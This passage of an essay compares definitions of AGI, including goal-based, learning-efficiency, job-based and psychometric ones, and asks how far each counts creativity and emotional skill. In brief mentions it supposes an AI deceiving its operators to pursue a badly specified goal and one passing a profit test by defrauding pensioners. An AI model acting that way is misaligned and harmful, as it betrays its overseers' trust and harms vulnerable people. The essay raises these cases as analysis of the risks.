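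That decision largely determines how much creativity and emotional skill can count. Legg and Hutter say that these qualities are relevant only if they measurably affect performance. They expect creativity, suitably defined, to have a significant effect, and think emotions may too. An agent might need an original strategy to succeed in an unfamiliar game, for example. An environment could also reward creative work directly, perhaps by giving points for every sonnet that a simulated reader enjoys. But a program that simulates a reader of sonnets would be very long. If it were 1,000 bits longer than a program for noughts and crosses, its weight would be smaller by a factor of $2^{1000}$. An environment that rewards consoling a friend would also need a long program, since people are complicated. The formula includes both tasks, but they have almost no direct influence on the score.

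Emotion can act as a control process by making one outcome matter more than another to a person, but Legg and Hutter's formula leaves much of this process outside the agent. They point out that people generate their own rewards internally, as when touching something hot causes pain. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent, but for convenience they make this system part of the environment. The agent therefore receives its priorities from elsewhere, as the General Problem Solver does.

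### Why writers on AI risk define intelligence by goals

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes general intelligence as the capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering events towards a goal, and "cross-domain" means doing so in many kinds of situation. The idea is close to Legg and Hutter's, and it suits people who worry about powerful AI because the harm a machine can do depends on what it can bring about. Whether the machine understands what it is doing, or feels anything, may make no difference to the people it harms.

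This kind of definition also separates the ability to achieve a goal from the merit of the goal. In ordinary speech, calling someone intelligent can suggest that they have sensible aims. If intelligence only means being good at achieving goals, a machine could be extremely intelligent and pursue a terrible goal, or carry out a harmless-sounding instruction in a terrible way. Morris and colleagues mention that an AI able to outperform its operators might deceive them to achieve a goal they had specified badly.

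Morris and colleagues discuss another goal-based test, proposed by DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI is given $100,000 and must make $1,000,000 within several months. They like that the task is complex and set in the real world, but warn that aiming only for profit may introduce risks. A machine could pass by inventing a useful product or by defrauding pensioners. Either method might take creativity, and the fraud would probably also take emotional skill, because the machine would have to understand its victims' hopes and fears. Under goal-based definitions, these abilities count whenever they help the machine reach its goal, even if it does harm in the process.

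The word "efficient" in MIRI's description is controversial. Legg and Hutter reject any requirement that an intelligent agent use limited computing resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They do count how quickly an agent learns from experience toward its intelligence, since a slow learner misses rewards.

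### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A fair comparison between systems has to account for what each one knew at the start (its "priors"), how much practice it had (its "experience") and how far the new tasks differ from anything it has met before (their "generalization difficulty").

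His argument begins with Allen Newell's 1973 list of the abilities involved in playing chess, including planning, evaluation and several forms of learning. People use these abilities, so it seemed reasonable to expect that a machine would need them too. But when Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, its builders had learned how to make a chess machine and not much about human thought. The program's skill came, in effect, from their own knowledge of the game, which they had written into it.

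Developers can also increase a system's skill by giving it more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with the right action. In a new situation, it copies the action from the closest match. With unlimited examples, this program could master any video game, but it would be no better at learning anything else. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found, within days, reliable ways to win. The system could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

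Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. A test of skill would rate them equal, but Chollet would normally call the first more intelligent. He would not if its programmer had written in the winning strategy, because the intelligence would then be the programmer's.

Chollet designed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now ARC-AGI, to go with the definition. A task in the original version has a few pairs of coloured grids, each with a "before" and an "after". The test-taker has to work out the rule connecting them and draw the "after" grid for a new "before". In an easy task, the rule might be to delete every shape except the largest. The next task has a different rule, so remembering the last one doesn't help much.

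Each part of the design corresponds to part of the definition. Giving only a handful of examples limits experience. Keeping some tasks secret makes it harder for developers to solve them and build the answers into their systems. The grids rely on simple ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, which most people learn early, so a large vocabulary or a good school gives little advantage. Chollet excludes abilities such as reading and writing. He considers them products of learning and thinks an efficient learner should acquire them easily.

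A score for correct answers still doesn't measure efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems that have attempted the test, reports that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a later version that comes closer to the definition by putting systems into unfamiliar interactive environments and counting the moves they need to solve each one. To beat the test, a system must use moves at least as efficiently as people do, on average, across all the secret environments. The number of moves is meant to stand for all the resources a system uses. It reflects data and risk fairly well, but it doesn't include the time or money spent working out each move.

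One objection is that learning efficiently is only part of intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, one speaker likes his definition and the other doubts that such a broad everyday idea can be reduced to it. For example, Chollet's measure would favour a student who picks up new operations quickly over an experienced surgeon who learns them slowly. Chollet could reply that the surgeon's skill is the result of earlier learning, and that the student will acquire it too, given time. That reply is consistent, but a definition could reasonably also give some credit for what the surgeon already knows.

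A system could also score well on the ARC test by being good at coloured-grid puzzles and little else. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that ARC has avoided the habits it was meant to correct, since laboratories now compete for the top score amid intense publicity. New versions with unfamiliar tasks partly address both problems, but someone has to keep producing them.

Chollet's definition allows for creative and emotional abilities. A tester could measure how many examples a system needs before it can write good verse in an unfamiliar form, or tell when a new colleague is annoyed. ARC-AGI has no such tasks. Finding the rule for a grid can require trying out several ideas, which is part of the creative process, but the answer is not a new product because the puzzle's designer already knows it. The puzzles do not require understanding or consoling anyone. A system with no feelings could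 also pass the test, and Chollet's definition does not require them.

### Jobs and economically valuable work

Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes at length from a 2005 paper by Nils Nilsson, a leading early AI researcher. Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which programs have to do jobs that people ordinarily do. The fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure how close AI was to human level. He took a sample of jobs from America's Job Bank, which listed more than 1,500 according to his *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). The sample included computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, and marriage and family counselor. Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that this was far too difficult, and his reply was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

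OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". This definition resembles Nilsson's test but differs in several ways.

| | Nilsson's employment test | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Jobs | Economically valuable work |
| Standard | Acceptable performance | Better than humans |
| Amount | A fraction that can rise to all jobs | Most of the work |
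| Independence | Not specified | Highly autonomous |
| Physical work | Included | Not specified |

The word "most" in the charter is ambiguous. Imagine an economy with nine jobs that pay $20,000 each and one that pays $500,000. A machine that could do only the nine lower-paid jobs could do 90 per cent of the jobs but only about 26 per cent of the work by value. It is also unclear whether manual work counts. Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests to them that the company did not mean to include manual work.

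Definitions based on work also differ on whether a machine must actually be doing the work. Nilsson first described the test in terms of automating jobs. He later wrote that the capability to automate them was enough, partly because many of today's jobs would disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. Morris and colleagues also prefer to require only the capability, because laws or public opposition might prevent a capable machine from being used. They read the charter as implying that AGI has to be in use, since work that nobody has asked for creates no economic value.

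In 2013, MIRI leaned towards Nilsson's test but raised the objection that it is unfair, because no single human could pass the professional exams for a long list of occupations. MIRI replied that many unusually capable people could pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI would learn much faster and never need to sleep.

The complaint that pay is a poor guide to intelligence is harder to answer. Nobody paid the father for thinking of a rule about his daughter's iPad, but a family counselor who suggested the same rule would have been doing economically valuable work. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that definitions like OpenAI's reduce complicated social and scientific questions to economic ones. Still, the labour market supplies a list of tasks that AI researchers did not choose. Morris and colleagues also accept that pay may indirectly capture some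 creativity and emotional skill, because creative people produce books and films, and emotional intelligence may help someone succeed as a chief executive.

Both abilities can therefore count as paid tasks, but how much they matter depends on the threshold. A machine would have to be an acceptable marriage counselor to get full marks on the employment test, but it could satisfy the charter while being hopeless at every form of art and care, provided these made up less than half of the valuable work. Felt emotion would normally be irrelevant, except perhaps if clients would pay only a counselor who had known grief. A machine without feelings could not sell them that service, however well it behaved.

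In October 2025, OpenAI wrote in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* that its revenue-sharing agreement with Microsoft would last until an expert panel verified that AGI had arrived. In April 2026, the companies agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 regardless of its technical progress. Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the changes to the contract, interpreted this as the end of the AGI clause. One day before the change, Altman (2026) repeated OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity in *Our principles*, but did not define AGI.

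### Levels of AGI

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" replaces a single threshold for AGI with the grid of generality and performance described earlier. Morris and colleagues also place several older definitions on the grid, and these definitions set quite different standards.

| Performance | Narrow example | Name for a general system | Older definition placed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Calculator | General Non-AI, such as people doing small tasks online | None |
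| 1: Emerging | Simple rule-based program | Emerging AGI | The 2023 claim by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that language models were already AGI |
| 2: Competent | Toxic-comment detector | Competent AGI | Legg's machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do |
| 3: Expert | DALL-E 2, an image generator | Expert AGI | None |
| 4: Exceptional, called "Virtuoso" in a 2024 version | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Virtuoso AGI in that version | OpenAI's charter |
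| 5: Superhuman | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Artificial superintelligence | None |

Morris and colleagues drew up six principles for a good definition, and the first is to judge capabilities, not processes. They argue that a definition requiring consciousness would be unusable because scientists have no agreed method for finding out whether a machine is conscious. Comparing a machine's workings with the brain also seems unnecessary to them, because transformers, the neural networks behind modern language models, succeed without learning as people do. They add that measures of process might become relevant to future definitions if researchers learn to read what happens inside these networks.

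Chollet's view that intelligence is the process and skill only its output suggests an objection. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, makes a related point in Scientific American. A high score on the bar exam does not show whether a machine can think flexibly or is repeating its training data, so the machine may not be able to do what a person with the same score could. Morris and colleagues can answer most of this without abandoning their principle. They treat learning new skills as a capability and require it for generality. They also want a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks, so that a system could not pass by relying on stored answers. If a machine kept passing new tests of every kind, it would be hard to say what practical ability it lacked.

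Morris and colleagues deliberately left the list of tasks out of their grid, arguing that people from many organisations and disciplines should help choose them. They explain that a tester could show a system has not reached a given level by finding things that people can typically do and the system cannot. They expect the pass mark to be a very high percentage of the tasks, but probably not 100%, because people have gaps in their abilities too. Burnell and colleagues later proposed ten faculties, which are a start on such a list.

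Creativity has a clearer place here than in the other definitions. Morris and colleagues want the benchmark to include it, along with social intelligence and the ability to work out what other people are thinking. They accept that some of these tasks will be open-ended, need human judgement and be difficult to score. Their grid already rates one system, DALL-E 2, on something like art. They put it at the Expert level because its pictures were better than most people could draw, despite its trouble with the number of fingers on a hand. But this rating reflects quality, and an expert copyist might get the same one without having a new idea.

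The pass mark could still make creativity and emotional skill optional. Suppose the benchmark had 100 tasks, nine of them creative or emotional, and a system needed 90 to pass. It could fail all nine and still pass with 91. Morris and colleagues leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory, such as metacognitive ones like learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. They do write that treating a machine as an equal partner or letting it act alone may only work well if it also has strong metacognitive abilities, among which they include social-emotional skills.

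## Which human abilities do psychological definitions of AGI include?

Morris and colleagues left others to choose the tasks for their levels. One shortcut is to borrow a list of human mental abilities from psychologists, who have been compiling them for over a century. Psychologists did not design these lists around what computers do well, which is an advantage, but a borrowed list also lacks any ability they left out unless the borrower adds it.

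In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from CHC theory, and McGrew is a co-author. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from McGrew's earlier work on the theory. They include reasoning, several kinds of knowledge and memory, and even smell and touch, but not creativity or emotion. Hendrycks and colleagues merged some of these abilities, split others and dropped those that depend on a body, which left ten domains.

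### The AGI Score

Each domain is worth 10%, and the total is a system's "AGI Score". A system has to reach 100% to count as AGI.

| Domain | What a system has to do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Know everyday facts, science, social science, history and culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Read, write and proofread English | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
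| On-the-spot reasoning | Solve unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Hold information in mind and change it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retain new information for days | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recall things quickly, without making them up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpret and generate images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Understand and produce speech, and follow music | 0% | 6% |
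| Speed | Do simple tasks as fast as a person | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The domains divide into smaller items, each with its own weight and usually a pass mark. GPT-5's 7% for reasoning consists of 2% out of 2% for deduction, 2% out of 4% for induction, 2% out of 2% for theory of mind (working out what other people think), 1% out of 1% for planning, and 0% for adaptation, a card-sorting task in which the sorting rule changes without warning. The induction test uses Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker has to find the rule behind a pattern. A system takes the test twice, once with the puzzles drawn and once with them described in words. Each time, it scores 0% if it does worse than the median person, 1% from the 50th percentile and 2% from the 90th.

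A tester might check memory storage by telling the system a short story or a telephone number and asking about it in a new session, after 48 hours' worth of other experience and with internet search and similar tools turned off. Both models scored zero. GPT-5 could work with a very long document during a conversation, but Hendrycks and colleagues count that ability under other domains and regard heavy reliance on it as a workaround for the missing memory.

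The standard is stricter than "a well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks require competition-level algebra, some multivariate calculus and a score in the top tenth of the population on Raven's matrices, so many university graduates would fall short. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% means mastery across the tested abilities, not just a college degree.

Both models are now old, so their total scores are weak evidence about current AI. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still showed only these two scores, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* was still using them in November. Todd, who did not rerun the tests, guesses in *Do we already have AGI?* that the later model GPT-5.4 would do better, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100%. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's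 co-authors, forecast a 50% chance that some system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later reaffirmed the forecast.

### How much a zero should count

GPT-5 loses ten points for scoring zero on memory storage, the most a system can lose in any one domain. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, considers this penalty far too lenient, because an ordinary average lets a system make up for a missing ability by being good at something else. Fourati argues that human abilities depend on one another, and that the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole.

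Fourati therefore uses a family of averages:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the system's percentage in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains, and $p$ controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When $p$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, the lowest scores have more influence. As $p$ approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single score of zero makes the overall result zero.

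A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth, or 0.0001%. GPT-5 then has a geometric mean of 16%. Fourati gives its ordinary average as 58%, although the domain scores above add up to 57%. GPT-4, which has four zeros, has a geometric mean close to 0%. The next table starts from the domain scores above and changes only GPT-5's memory storage score.

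| Memory storage | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0% |
| 0.0001% (Fourati's floor) | 57% | about 15% |
| 1% | 57.1% | about 39% |
| 30% | 60% | about 54% |

Going from no memory to very slight memory hardly changes the average but greatly raises the geometric mean. This draws attention to the missing ability, but it also makes Fourati's 16% depend heavily on the choice of floor. A floor of 1% would have more than doubled it. Without a floor, the zero for memory would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero, the same as a system that can do nothing, which can't be right for a model that does calculus.

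Fourati recognises that the strictest averages are too harsh and prefers to average the results over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. Fourati supports this by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a later edition of Chollet's grid puzzles. This is weak evidence, because the share of puzzles a system solves and an average of ten abilities are different quantities, and there is no particular reason to expect them to match.

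A system can reach 100% on any of these averages only by reaching 100% in every domain, so the choice of average matters only for systems that fall short. Aguilera Briones also reads the definition as requiring a system to match an educated adult in every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing a system's separate scores, called its cognitive profile, along with the total.

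Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. Some abilities are more closely tied to *g* than others in people, so Reynolds suggests illustrative weights from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed. Reynolds also complains that equal weights penalize a lack of memory too little. Yet the suggested weight for memory storage is only 7%, so GPT-5's zero would lower its total less than under equal weights, and the total would rise to about 64%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because abilities that predict a person's other abilities may not do so in a machine. Reynolds replies that equal weights are also a strong assumption. That is true, but weights taken from human test scores don't obviously suit machines any better.

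Reynolds also argues, more convincingly, that a single round of testing can't show whether an ability lasts. A system that reasons well today might do much worse on similar problems tomorrow. Reynolds would repeat the tests after a delay and under altered conditions to see whether the system's strengths and weaknesses stay the same.

### Creativity and emotion in the AGI Score

Creativity and emotion have no domain of their own, but parts of both are scattered among the items.

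| Item | Domain | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideational fluency | Memory retrieval | 1% | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute |
| Expressional fluency | Memory retrieval | 1% | Describe a sunset so as to evoke three different moods |
| Alternative solution fluency | Memory retrieval | 1% | List ways to get a reluctant child to go to school |
| Figural fluency | Memory retrieval | 1% | Make as many designs as possible by joining dots |
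| Visual generation | Visual processing | 3% | Produce a picture of a horse with eight legs |
| Theory of mind | Reasoning | 2% | Judge whether a shopper knows that the crisps inside a closed can are mouldy |
| Cognitive empathy | General knowledge | None of its own; part of common sense (2%) | Say whether people would be angry about cruelty to children |
| Recognising facial expressions | Visual processing | None of its own; part of perception (4%) | Classify a picture of a face |

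The pencil question is a classic test of divergent thinking. Testers compare the number and originality of the system's answers with people's, and the system passes if it does at least as well as a typical well-educated adult. The test is filed under memory, which seems odd, although a person who lists uses for a pencil is partly searching through things they already know. Passing adds one percentage point to the AGI Score.

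Hendrycks and colleagues describe image generation as a measurable proxy for "high-level conceptual and imaginative synthesis". But most of their examples are requests for something specific, such as a black leather chair or a labelled elephant, and the tester checks whether the picture matches. The essay test rewards clarity and organisation. The definition of auditory processing includes working "creatively" with sound, but the test items involve tasks like repeating a rhythm or picking out a wrong note, and none involve composing. The memory tests include a limerick, but the system only has to repeat it two days later.

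On a generous count, the four kinds of fluency and image generation make up 7% of the total. They cover some of the thinking involved in creative work and the ability to make pictures on request. A system could get the full 7% without producing a story, tune or theory that anyone considered both new and good.

On emotion, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that several domains include interpersonal skills. This is partly right, but the tests measure those skills rather indirectly. The two benchmarks named for common sense cover physical knowledge and moral judgement, and neither is mainly about what someone feels. Their definition of theory of mind covers beliefs, intentions and desires, which people need to understand as much to deceive others as to counsel them. Their example concerns only what a shopper knows.

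Faces come under image recognition, one of five perception tasks. A system gets 2% for being proficient at one of the five and 4% for all of them, so a system that is very poor with faces could still get 2%. The benchmarks named for image recognition, ImageNet and ImageNet-R, are broad collections of pictures that were not designed to test whether a system can tell a fearful face from a surprised one.

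No item requires a system to comfort anyone, or to have or regulate emotions of its own. In one item, the system must repeat a sentence about spilling coffee on a shirt, adding a sigh in the middle, but this counts towards auditory working memory. A question about which part of the brain is associated with fear tests knowledge of psychology.

Small weights matter more at a mark like the 95% in Khoja's forecast than at 100%, where a system would need every point. At 95%, a system could fail theory of mind and three of the four idea-producing items, because together they are worth only five points.

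The gaps come only partly from the CHC model. Hendrycks and colleagues name a matching CHC ability for deduction and for induction but none for theory of mind, which they include anyway. They also include image generation, although they concede that people often need tools to put a complicated mental picture on paper. They could likewise have added a test of original writing or of comforting someone.

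### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues proposed ten faculties, drawing on a wider range of research, including brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of the mind. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting impulses). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

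Their proposed test has three stages:

1. Give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. Work out what percentage of those people the system beats in each faculty, and report the ten percentages as its cognitive profile.

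If a system beats 99% of people at reasoning, 80% at memory and 30% at social cognition, its profile lists the three figures separately, without a total that could hide the low score. Burnell and colleagues would conclude that the system has a significant weakness and would probably struggle with some real tasks. They would be more impressed by a system above the human median in all ten faculties, and still more by one at the 99th percentile in all ten.

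Probably fewer than half of people score above the median in all ten faculties. The share would be half if the faculties were perfectly correlated and one in 1,024 if they were independent. The existence of *g* suggests that the true figure lies somewhere in between.

The profile still involves some averaging, because each faculty gets a single score. The simplest method that Burnell and colleagues mention is to combine the results of all the faculty's tasks. A system could therefore get a respectable score for social cognition if it negotiates very well but fails to notice that someone is upset.

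Creativity is not one of the ten abilities in Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy. They discuss it separately and count producing varied ideas as part of cognitive flexibility, but the taxonomy's entry for cognitive flexibility mentions only switching between tasks, concepts or ways of thinking. A tester could therefore follow the entry by using only a card-sorting game, which does not require producing ideas.

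Burnell and colleagues include scientific creativity under problem solving, as "knowledge discovery", the ability to generate novel hypotheses, experiments and solutions to scientific questions. They have no equivalent entry for artistic creativity. Their generation faculty covers grammar, word choice and clear speech, and they explain that it concerns how well a system carries out an output, not how it decides what to produce. They mention image generation only as something AI can do and people can't, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it a weight of 3%. This treatment of creativity resembles Rochester's 1955 view of it as originality in solving problems.

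Emotional skill has a larger place in the taxonomy by Burnell and colleagues than in the AGI Score. Under social cognition, the taxonomy includes reading faces, tone of voice and body language, and its version of theory of mind explicitly covers emotions. Under speech, it lists the ability to express a wide range of emotions by varying the voice. The social skills it names are cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion, and Burnell and colleagues warn that the last two could be harmful. Comforting someone is not named, so it would have to come under the general ability to respond appropriately in social situations.

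The taxonomy has no entry for having an emotion or regulating one, but it includes some of emotion's control functions under other names. "Stimulus-driven attention" lets a sudden change interrupt whatever the system is doing, much as alarm interrupts a person. "Conflict resolution" deals with contradictory goals, and reinforcement learning uses rewards and punishments. A machine could do all of these without anything we would ordinarily call emotion.

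The framework does not yet have tests for all its categories, and its published profiles describe imaginary systems. When Google announced the framework, Burnell and colleagues launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests in the five areas with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. These areas include cognitive flexibility and most of the emotional skills, so even the parts of creativity and emotion that the taxonomy covers were among the hardest to test.

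### Frameworks that list creativity or emotion separately

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives creativity its own scale. Its AI Capability Indicators, still in a trial version, compare AI with human skills in nine areas: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. They are a way of tracking AI and don't set a threshold for AGI, but they show that a committee of experts can describe levels of creativity if it wants to. Each scale has five levels. In shortened form, the two that matter most here are:

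| Level | Creativity | Social interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Useful imitation, like a cover band's | Scripted responses to basic cues |
| 2 | Useful and new | Detects emotions from tone and context; remembers a little |
| 3 | Useful, new and surprising | Reads body language; manages basic emotional exchanges |
| 4 | Adapts its work to the occasion, about as well as the general population | Understands how intense an emotion is and how it affects behaviour |
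| 5 | Sets its own creative goals and equals world-class human creators | Understands emotions deeply and fits into any social setting |

The first three levels of creativity concern the product and closely follow the usual criteria of value, novelty and surprise. The higher levels concern the process, including whether the system judges its own work and decides what to make. This makes some cases hard to place. For example, an international bestseller is one of the examples for level 5, but if a machine wrote one because its owner told it to, the book might belong at level 5 and the machine's independence well below it. Morris and colleagues would presumably judge only the book.

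The ratings are also uncertain. The OECD finds novelty and surprise in recent generative models, which would put them at level 3, but it adds that most generative systems struggle to surprise. It also says that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, found surprising strategies, so a narrow system can do well on this scale. The OECD acknowledges that no comprehensive benchmark for AI creativity exists. Its experts relied on examples, and their ratings date from the time of ChatGPT 4o, which newer models have since overtaken.

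The OECD has no separate scale for emotion. Its social interaction scale includes "affective skills" as one of seven dimensions, alongside others such as social memory and having a body. ChatGPT 4o was at level 2, partly because it had no body or sense of identity. Sony's robot dog AIBO was also at level 2 because, although it had a body and a basic identity, it was worse at solving social problems. We therefore can't infer much from a rating of 2 about how well either system handled emotion. The OECD also attributes AI's habit of offering generic reassurance to poor "emotion self-regulation". It is unclear what a system without emotions would be regulating, and none of the five levels requires a system to feel anything.

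An older and broader list appears in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, which Sam Adams, Ben Goertzel and colleagues published in 2012. The areas of competence they associated with a human-level machine include emotion and "building and creation", which have the same status as reasoning, memory and learning. These areas are easier to list than to measure, but the list shows that people who wanted to build AGI did not always think of it as analytical ability alone.

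| Framework | Reasoning and memory | Physical skill | Creativity | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Definition of AGI* | Included | Omitted, apart from moving a virtual pointer | In part: producing ideas (4%) and images (3%) | In part: recognising emotions and understanding other minds, mostly inside broader items; having or regulating emotion omitted |
| Burnell and colleagues | Included | Included as motor control | In part: flexible thinking and scientific discovery; artistic work omitted | In part: recognising, understanding and expressing emotions; having or regulating them omitted |
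| OECD | Included | Included, with two scales | Included, with its own scale | In part: affective skills, within social interaction; felt emotion omitted |
| Adams and colleagues | Included | Included | Included, as building and creation | Included, as its own area |

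## Is analytical ability separate from creativity and emotional skill?

Psychologists mostly find that analytical ability, creativity and emotional skill are partly connected in people, though the strength of the connection depends a good deal on how the abilities are tested. This is awkward for a definition of AGI that concentrates on reasoning, because people are tempted to infer more from a score than it supports. The definition would lose little if people who reason well were nearly always creative and good with emotions too, since a reasoning test would then indicate all three abilities. If the abilities were completely unrelated, it would at least measure one clear thing, and nobody would have grounds for reading anything else into the score.

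### How factor analysis produces *g*

Chooi, Long and Thompson (2014), in *The Sternberg Triarchic Abilities Test (Level-H) is a Measure of g*, gave 343 students at two universities a multiple-choice test that Sternberg had designed to measure his three abilities separately. The scores correlated as follows:

| | Analytical | Creative | Practical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
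| Creative | 0.60 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Practical | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1 |

A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Psychologists call a table in which every correlation is positive a "positive manifold". In factor analysis, a statistician looks for a small number of unobserved quantities that would reproduce the table. With a single factor, each correlation should equal the product of the two tests' loadings, as in Spearman's school data, which gives three equations:

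$$\lambda_A\lambda_C = 0.60 \qquad \lambda_A\lambda_P = 0.64 \qquad \lambda_C\lambda_P = 0.57$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives $\lambda_A^2 = 0.60 \times 0.64 / 0.57 \approx 0.67$, so the analytical loading is about 0.82. The same method gives loadings of about 0.73 for creative and 0.78 for practical. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance (the spread in people's scores) that the factor accounts for. The average share here is about 60%.

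The one-factor model fits the three tests perfectly, but this is not evidence for *g*, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. With four or more tests, there are more correlations than loadings (six and four, for four tests), so the model can fail. This is one reason researchers use large batteries of tests.

Many researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that varies most from person to person. This total also includes variance specific to single tests, so it usually accounts for a larger share of the variance, about 74% for the table above. Percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable, which matters for the studies of AI below.

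### Why a factor need not be a cause

Test scores can correlate positively without a general ability in the brain. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) mentions three other explanations. The oldest is Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, from 1916. Suppose the mind had 100 small, unrelated processes and no general ability, and each test drew on 60 of the processes at random. Two tests would share 36 processes on average, and if every process counted equally, their scores would correlate at 36/60, or 0.60. This is the same as the correlation between analytical and creative scores in the table.

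Another explanation is mutualism, the theory that abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary reads more easily, and reading teaches her more words and facts. According to process overlap theory, different tests require a few of the same processes, such as keeping attention on the task. Both theories predict a *g* that summarises people's scores without causing them.

Which theory is right affects whether we should expect the correlation between creativity and reasoning in people to extend to machines. If mutualism is right, the two may go together in people because of how children develop, and a language model doesn't develop that way. If overlap is right, the correlation should extend only to machines that use the same shared processes.

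### The dispute over Sternberg's theory

Sternberg and his collaborators tested his theory in the Rainbow Project by trying to predict students' first-year college grades. *WICS* (Sternberg, Bonney and colleagues, 2012) reports that the team recruited 1,013 students from eight four-year colleges, five community colleges and two high schools, and analysed data from the 793 undergraduates. The team measured analytical ability with the SAT, an American college admissions test, and extra multiple-choice questions.

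The team tested creative and practical ability with multiple-choice questions, like the puzzles about money falling off trees, and with tasks that were open-ended or asked students to judge situations. For creative ability, students wrote short stories with titles such as "The Octopus's Sneakers", told stories aloud from collages and wrote captions for cartoons. Trained judges rated the results for novelty, quality and fit to the task. For practical ability, students watched films of awkward moments in college life and rated possible responses. In one film, a student asking a professor for a letter of recommendation gradually realises from the professor's manner that the professor doesn't know who he is. This arguably tests emotional skill as much as practical ability.

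Adding the Rainbow measures to the SAT roughly doubled the share of variance in college grades that the team could predict. Doubling that share raises the correlation by a factor of only about 1.4, from 0.30 to 0.42, for example, but that is still a useful gain. However, the SAT is a rather easy standard to beat, because when the team combined it with high school grades, only the high school grades independently predicted college grades.

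The factor analysis supported the theory less well, because the three factors it found did not match the theory's three abilities. One factor consisted of the creative performance tasks, another of the practical performance tasks, and the third of all the multiple-choice tests, including those meant to measure creative and practical ability. Sternberg and colleagues concluded that a test's format strongly affects what it measures. In *Successful intelligence*, Sternberg (2015) treats the multiple-choice factor as the "general" one that conventional tests produce.

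This reply to believers in *g* is partly convincing, but it also weakens his own case. If a shared format can make different tests cluster, the storytelling and caption tasks may cluster because judges rated both, not because both measure creativity. The result is also consistent with the suspicion that his counterfactual puzzles are really reasoning tests.

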